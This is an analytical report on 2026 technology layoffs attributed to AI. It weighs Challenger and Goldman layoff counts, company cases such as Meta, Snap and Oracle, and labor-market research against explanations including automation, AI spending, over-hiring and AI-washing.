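Technology cuts rose by 14,641 in April, while AI-attributed cuts rose by 6,149. Microsoft's offer could explain most of the difference. October 2025 had almost the same number of technology cuts as April 2026 but about 9,500 more AI-attributed cuts across all industries, so the two counts were closer in October than in April.

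May's technology and AI totals differ by only 337, but they don't cover exactly the same cuts, because most of the 5,731 FinTech cuts that month also cited AI. If "most" means more than half, AI accounted for at most 93% of technology cuts.

Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, the highest monthly count since the category began and 17,089 more than in April. Technology cuts rose by only 4,881. FinTech, which had no cuts in April, could account for up to 5,731 more of the increase in AI-attributed cuts. The remaining 6,500 or so must have come from other industries or from technology companies citing AI for a larger share of their cuts.

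AI-attributed cuts and technology cuts were both low from August through October. AI-attributed cuts then rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, while technology cuts rose by fewer than 1,400. At least 14,043 of November's AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, must have been outside technology. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's release, noted that most companies citing AI that month were outside the technology industry.

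Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) names two of them, Procter & Gamble and Allstate, which both cited AI as one factor among others.

Procter & Gamble may account for most of the November increase. Compared with November 2025, Consumer Products cuts rose by 14,503 and cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose by 14,410. These similar increases suggest that Challenger counted the company's plan as roughly 14,000 job cuts. If Challenger attributed them all to AI, all other US employers combined would account for only about 7,000 AI-attributed cuts. The spread of AI-attributed cuts beyond technology would then come largely from one plan that runs to 2030.

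### The running total since 2023

Challenger attributed 214,218 cuts to AI from 2023 through November 2026, about 6% of all cuts it recorded in that period. Two-thirds of the cuts attributed to AI came in 2026.

The March 2026 report's running total of job cuts attributed to AI since 2023 is too high. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported 107,094, but the 71,825 cuts recorded by the end of 2025 plus the first quarter's 27,645 come to 99,470. The difference of 7,624 equals January's figure, so the firm almost certainly counted that month twice. The error also raised AI's share of all cuts since 2023 from 3.4% to 3.7%. It does not affect the monthly figures, and the November total is correct.

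Goldman Sachs separately counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total through October was 193,226, about 7% lower. A slightly broader definition of AI could explain the gap of about 15,000, since Challenger listed more cuts than that under Technological Update in 2025 alone. The two counts support each other on how often companies blame AI for layoffs, but both rely on what companies say, so their agreement isn't evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

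## What explains the technology cuts?

Cost pressure from AI spending is probably the best explanation for most of April's technology cuts, even though payroll savings could pay for only a few percent of that spending. This judgment rests largely on Oracle and Microsoft, whose cuts probably made up most of the month's technology total. Other causes played a part in 2026. AI had taken over some of the work, some companies had hired too many people or too many managers, and executives had reason to think investors would like to hear about AI.

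### The reasons companies gave

Meta came closest to saying that it was cutting jobs to help pay for AI. In a memo quoted in OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". She didn't mention AI in that sentence, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026) also took it to mean AI spending. In the text published by Business Today (2026), Gale said she was writing before the details were ready because the plan had leaked, so her wording is less likely to be a polished message to investors.

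Snap gave several reasons for its layoffs. Its chief executive, Spiegel (2026), wrote in *Organizational Changes at Snap* that the company faced a "crucible moment" and needed to work faster while "pivoting towards profitable growth". He also referred to "rapid advancements in artificial intelligence", which TheWrap quoted in the headline of *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees* (2026). He expected the changes to lower yearly costs by more than $500 million.

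Amazon cut jobs in January because it was restructuring its layers of managers, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026). Andy Challenger also blamed over-hiring and thought AI had played a smaller part.

| Company | Reason given or reported | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Efficiency and offsetting other investments | AI spending |
| Snap | Advances in AI and the need for profit | AI doing the work, along with ordinary cost-cutting |
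| Block | AI | AI doing the work |
| Amazon | Fewer layers of management | Over-hiring |
| Oracle | Layoffs while it was financing AI data centers | AI spending (inference) |
| Microsoft | Early retirement while it was building data centers | AI spending (inference) |

For Oracle and Microsoft, the AI-spending explanation is an inference from what the companies were doing at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was racing to build data centers around the world and had announced new AI investments in Japan and Australia that month. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the spending led to the cuts.

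### Is AI doing the work?

If AI has replaced part of the work, companies should be able to maintain output with fewer people. The cuts should also fall mainly on work that AI does well, such as routine programming and customer support, and the jobs should not come back.

TechRepublic's *Tech Layoffs Continue* (2026) reported that Snap explained its own job cuts by saying AI made a smaller team just as capable. Snap had an incentive to present the cuts that way, and its claim is a forecast, which is weaker evidence than output measured after the employees have left.

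Experiments show that AI speeds up some of the work technology companies do. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reviews them. In one, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed tasks 56% faster. In another, gains in software development ranged from 10% to 30%, depending on the company. At a large call center, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15%, mostly by helping novices. Several of these experiments used models that are now years old, so the gains in 2026 may have been larger.

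A company whose programmers work faster does not necessarily need fewer of them, however. It may have more software to write, or testing and approval may hold up the work. About 90% of executives in an Atlanta Federal Reserve study believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies, according to business researcher Mark Ma's Fortune article *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The study also covered companies outside technology, most of which use AI less than technology companies do.

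Some companies also found that they had cut too many jobs. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that, in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI later rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

#### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. The paper found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were largest in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

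*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in the July 2025 data.

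The pattern remained when the study excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so layoffs at a few large technology companies can't account for it. It also remained after controlling for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But the gap shrank after accounting for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap was also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The study calls its results descriptive and does not claim to measure how much of the gap AI caused.

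Government data show a similar gap but cast doubt on its cause. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses employment data by industry and state from the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It compares workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in industries highly exposed to generative AI and in all others. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in the exposed industries had fallen about 16% relative to what the other three groups would suggest.

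The researchers then applied the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found relative declines of about 15% and 18%. No one had generative AI then, so an ordinary downturn in hiring can produce a gap of this size. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, while their employment appears to have risen slightly in the recent one, so the comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

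Their results from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, were less stable. The main estimate was a relative decline of about 12%, but it shrank to 2%, with a wide margin of error, when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally.

#### What this means for the April cuts

Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers, it would explain only part of the April cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more workers leaving, and Challenger's count of job cuts doesn't include reduced hiring.

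Microsoft's buyout offer, which went mostly to senior people, is especially hard to explain as automation. In the payroll data, experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations showed no comparable loss of employment. Microsoft also selected people mainly by age and length of service, whereas a company trying to cut work that AI could now do would have selected them by their tasks. Microsoft's criteria make more sense as a way to lower payroll, since long-serving employees tend to be expensive.

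The automation explanation fits Block and Snap better, because both linked their cuts to AI and neither builds data centers on a scale close to Meta's. It could also fit Oracle if the company cut programmers and support staff because AI tools had made them unnecessary. A breakdown of Oracle's layoffs by occupation would help determine whether it did.

### Could payroll savings pay for AI infrastructure?

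A company may cut a job to free up money for AI even if AI can't do the work. In his firm's report on the April cuts, Andy Challenger said that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is." If he is right, the largest cuts should come at the companies whose AI spending is rising fastest, and they should include expensive employees in many kinds of work.

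Some evidence beyond the April announcements supports him. Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. When companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced more AI-related job cuts. Some companies began layoffs before investing, to free up capital. That order is hard to explain if AI was already doing the work. The overall correlation is weaker evidence, because a chief executive enthusiastic about AI may both buy more of it and expect to need fewer people.

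#### Meta's savings and its 2026 spending

Meta is the clearest example because it announced its spending forecast and layoffs at about the same time. In April, it expected capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure, according to Fortune (2026). It planned to lay off about 8,000 people.

Snap expected to save more than $500 million a year by cutting about 1,000 jobs, or roughly $500,000 per job. This is a rough estimate of what a company saves per job cut. Some of Snap's savings may have come from sources other than payroll, and Meta's average could be higher or lower, so a wide range is safer than a single figure.

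| Assumed yearly saving per job | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.8% to 2.1% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 3.0% to 3.5% |
| $1,000,000 | $8.0 billion | 5.9% to 7.0% |

If each job costs $500,000 a year, a full year's savings from the layoffs would pay for about 12 days of Meta's capital expenditure. The saving in 2026 would be smaller, about $2.5 billion before severance, because the layoffs were not due to begin until May 20. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open positions, which would avoid another $3 billion a year at the same cost per job, although Meta was not yet paying anyone in those positions.

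Meta could not have financed its expansion through layoffs alone, even by dismissing everyone. It had 78,865 employees, according to AdNews' *Meta cuts 10% of staff* (2026). If each cost $500,000 a year, dismissing them all would save about $39 billion a year, but Meta's planned capital expenditure had risen by around $50 billion in one year.

The saving looks much more important in Meta's profits than in its cash spending, because accounting rules spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company expects to use it. If Meta spread the extra $50 billion over six years, for example, its yearly expenses would rise by about $8.3 billion, and a payroll saving of $4 billion would offset nearly half of that. Buildings last longer than six years and chips may not last that long, but with figures like these an executive could reasonably describe the layoffs as offsetting the investments.

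That advantage weakens if spending keeps rising, because each new year of investment adds to Meta's expenses, while cutting a job lowers its payroll only once. To keep offsetting half of the increase, Meta would need further cuts of similar size.

#### The industry as a whole

The same calculation gives a small figure for the whole industry. Companies worldwide are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs research described in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If each of the 178,450 technology cuts announced through November saved $500,000 a year, the total would be $89 billion, or at most 9% of that spending. This estimate is very likely too high, because many of the jobs were abroad, where pay is often lower, and some of the planned cuts never took place.

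Andy Challenger's remark is therefore persuasive as a description of how companies budget, but not as a claim that layoffs are paying for the data centers. A company with fast-rising AI costs may try to slow the growth of all its other expenses to limit the fall in its profit margin. The saving could also matter more at a company with less spare cash than Meta. Oracle may be one, since it cut its workforce by a net 21,000 while financing a large data-center expansion.

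The explanation is weak for companies such as Snap that are not making investments on this scale. It also doesn't show why a company would choose layoffs over borrowing more, paying smaller dividends or buying back fewer shares, all of which could raise more money. Executives may simply have wanted to show that they were controlling costs.

### Were companies correcting earlier over-hiring?

Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic, and many then found they had more staff than they needed. If that explains the 2026 cuts, the companies that grew fastest should have made the deepest cuts, and managers and recruiters should have been as much at risk as programmers. The cuts should also have happened whether or not AI had improved.

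The approximate headcounts below come from company annual reports through 2025, and through 2026 for Oracle. For the other companies, the 2026 figures are the 2025 headcounts minus the announced cuts, ignoring any new hiring. Oracle's figures are for May, when its fiscal year ends, and the others are for December.

| Company | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 45,000 | 86,000 | 79,000 | About 71,000 |
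| Block | 3,800 | 12,400 | About 10,000 | About 6,000 |
| Snap | 3,200 | 5,300 | 5,300 | About 4,400 |
| Oracle | 136,000 | 143,000 | 162,000 | 141,000 |

Block fits the over-hiring explanation best. Its workforce more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, and its 2026 cut was the largest of the four by percentage. Even afterward, it had over 50% more employees than in 2019. Block linked its layoffs to AI, but these figures suggest that it could have cut jobs without AI.

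Meta's layoffs are harder to explain because the company had already made a large correction. It cut more than 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, as SiliconANGLE noted, and its headcount fell to about 67,000 by the end of 2023. It then added nearly 12,000 people over two years. The 2026 layoffs undid most of that growth, so calling them a correction of pandemic hiring would be misleading. Meta may have over-hired a second time, but the pandemic would not explain that.

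Oracle's headcount hardly grew between 2019 and 2022, then jumped the following year, largely because the company bought Cerner, a medical-records company. Its 2026 cuts brought the workforce back to about its size before the purchase. Some of the cuts may have removed duplicate jobs left over from the merger, but that is unlikely to be the main reason so long after the purchase.

Microsoft grew by more than half, from 144,000 employees in June 2019 to 228,000 in June 2025, so it could have had surplus staff as well. Amazon's workforce doubled from about 800,000 at the end of 2019 to 1.6 million two years later, but most of those employees work in warehouses and delivery. The January cuts were in corporate jobs, and the total doesn't show whether Amazon had surplus staff there.

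Headcount alone can't show that a company is overstaffed. Revenue also grew at most of these companies, and a business that doubles its sales may need more staff. A better test would compare corporate headcount with revenue, or count the layers of management between the chief executive and the most junior employee.

Over-hiring also does little to explain the timing. The hiring boom had ended by late 2022, but Challenger's count of technology job cuts doubled between January–February and April–May 2026. Companies may put off unpopular cuts until they have a good excuse. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made a version of this argument in a March 2026 interview that SIEPR cites, saying that companies were 75% overstaffed and that AI was the "silver bullet excuse" for cutting staff. His figure is far higher than the cuts suggest.

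Higher interest rates are a related possible explanation. SIEPR cites two papers that found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released that November. When borrowing is expensive, it is harder to justify employing people whose work may not earn a return for years. Higher rates help explain the weak hiring of 2022 and 2023 better than the cuts of spring 2026, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers was still widening well after rates had peaked.

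### Do investors reward companies for blaming AI?

Critics call it AI-washing when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. A company may prefer that explanation because it suggests progress, while falling sales or poor planning would make managers look bad. Andy Challenger suggested such an incentive in February, saying that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention" AI.

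If he was right, share prices should rise when companies announce AI layoffs, and by more than after similar layoffs that companies explained differently. The best available test suggests they usually don't. Ma and his colleagues found an average return close to zero around announcements of AI-related layoffs. The market reaction was negative or close to zero for more than half of the events. Block's shares, however, jumped.

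A smaller count by CNBC, the business news channel, is less useful. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reported that 13 of 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI were trading lower on May 15 than on the day they announced the cuts, by an average of about 25%. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) used the count as evidence that investors had stopped believing in AI-driven savings.

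The numbers can't support that conclusion. The 25% average leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. The count also covers a different length of time for each company and does not compare their shares with the market or their industry. Salesforce shares fell about 32%, for example, but software shares in general may have been falling for reasons unrelated to its layoffs. The list also seems to be mislabeled, because it includes the freelance marketplace Fiverr, an Israeli company that is not in the S&P 500.

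Snap shows why a jump in share price after layoffs is hard to interpret. Its shares rose about 8% on news of its layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). They were still down about 31% for the year. Irenic Capital Management, an investment firm that had been campaigning for changes at Snap, had recommended cutting about 1,000 jobs. Investors may have welcomed the $500 million in savings or Snap's willingness to follow Irenic's advice, and cared little about AI.

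CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gave the more extreme example of Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose about 600% after it said it would switch from footwear to AI. But Allbirds was announcing a new business, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors respond to layoffs.

A near-zero average return does not rule out AI-washing. Executives might mention AI because they wrongly expect it to raise the share price, or because they want to keep the price from falling. They may also be speaking to employees, customers or the board. By Goldman's count, more than half of the information-technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned AI and labor together on their third-quarter earnings calls. With so many companies doing this, a single mention may no longer move a share price much.

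Some of the best-known accusations of AI-washing come from people who would benefit if the public blamed managers instead of AI for job losses, including Andreessen and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman said in February 2026 that technology companies were AI-washing, according to one of the articles SIEPR cites. Both may be right, and labor economists who don't sell AI are skeptical too, but the benefit to Altman and Andreessen is a reason to give their remarks less weight than the share-price study.

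AI-washing is also an unlikely explanation for Meta's layoffs, since Gale referred only to "other investments" and published her memo early because of a leak. It is more plausible at Snap, which was under pressure from an investor, and at Block, which had grown very quickly. At both companies, though, AI could have been one real reason among several.

### How can AI matter in technology but not in the national figures?

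Most economy-wide studies have found little sign that AI is reducing total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has tracked the question since 2025. In an article for Brookings, its researchers described their original method, which measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that large-scale automation would shrink the share of workers in the jobs most at risk, but they found broad stability.

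The Lab's October 2026 update similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

Other evidence also suggests that AI has had little effect on employment. SIEPR found that the unemployment rate for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of businesses reported that AI had affected their employment, with gains as common as losses. A study of Danish workers found that AI changed how they divided their tasks and time, but not their hours, earnings or employment.

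AI adoption may even accompany job growth. SIEPR cites a 2026 study by Ramp, an expense-management company, in which firms that adopted business AI tools increased employment by 10% over the next two years. Growing firms may have been more likely to buy the tools, so the result doesn't show that AI created those jobs.

AI may also have affected wages before jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with heavy AI use, but they detected no effect on employment. The finding is hard to apply to technology companies because the wage effect was largest among low-paid workers and absent among top earners. It also differs from the payroll research, which found that young workers'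 employment had changed more than their base pay.

These results don't rule out an effect in technology, mainly because the industry is small compared with the labor market. The 33,361 technology cuts announced in April equal about 0.02% of US jobs. If every technology cut announced through November had been in the United States, and nobody affected had found new work, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a national study could easily miss.

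Technology companies also use AI much more than other employers. Lichtenberg reported that about 25% of US business establishments used it by late 2026, compared with more than 60% in computing and publishing. Any effect on employment should therefore appear in these industries first. Goldman's researchers saw weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August they described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". A Goldman memo in late October suggested that the effects had begun to spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

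In June, Goldman estimated a net loss of only about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, which is under 1% of the number of people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

New jobs elsewhere can also hide losses in the national total. Goldman estimated that construction employment related to data centers had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg pointed out that it would be a mistake to subtract the layoffs companies blamed on AI from this number, because the layoff count is a tally of announcements, while Goldman's figure is an estimated departure from a trend. The construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished. But the estimate shows how AI spending could reduce office jobs at a technology company while creating jobs for electricians.

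Industry data can also exaggerate AI's role, because one month's increase in layoffs across a broad category is weak evidence of AI-related losses. Ed Yardeni, an economist who runs a research firm, told CBS News that layoffs in professional and business services had risen by 150,000 over the year to March, and took this as some evidence of such losses. In April, however, layoffs in those industries were 7% lower than a year earlier.

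A study of occupations could also miss much of what happened at technology companies. If Meta lays off programmers and banks hire them, the number of programmers in the country doesn't change. Amazon's corporate cut probably affected many occupations, so it would barely change the share of workers in any one of them. The Yale results are strong evidence against large-scale job losses from AI, but much weaker evidence about why particular companies laid people off.

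### Which explanations can be true together?

Automation and AI spending can both contribute to the same job cuts. A company that spends heavily on AI has to control other costs, and it may do so by cutting the teams whose work AI has made easier. In that case, the company cuts jobs because of the spending and chooses which ones based on automation. Over-hiring can make the cuts larger, since a company with spare staff can lose many workers without losing much output.

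Over-hiring and AI-washing fit together even more naturally. A company that has too many managers gains nothing by admitting that it hired badly, so it may blame AI instead. AI-washing is harder to combine with automation for the same jobs, because a company that has replaced the work with AI is telling the truth. It could still exaggerate by attributing 1,000 cuts to AI when AI had replaced the work of only 200 people.

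The evidence needed to separate these explanations would mostly have to come from the companies themselves:

- If AI is doing the work, the cuts should follow AI use within each company. Teams that used it most before the layoffs should lose the most people and still produce as much afterward.
- If AI spending is the cause, companies that unexpectedly raise their investment plans should go on to cut more jobs than similar companies that don't, including jobs AI can't do.
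- If companies were correcting over-hiring, the cuts should be deepest where headcount had outgrown revenue, and should stop once the two are back in line.
- If companies were trying to please investors, their statements to shareholders should stress AI more than internal memos and legal notices about the same layoffs.

Records of what happens to the jobs afterward would be especially useful. A company that refills a position within a year probably hadn't automated it, while one that moves the work to contractors or to a cheaper country was probably trying to save money. Meng and Chen call for similar data on hiring, replacement and departures at individual employers, linked to measures of AI use taken before the employer made its decision. Without that link, a fall in employment at a company that uses AI could be the result of weak sales or high interest rates.

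According to *Human Resources Director*, Challenger and the labor-market data company Lightcast both argue that companies citing AI in a layoff plan should name the work that AI is changing. If companies listed the affected tasks and the tools replacing them, researchers could check those claims a year later.
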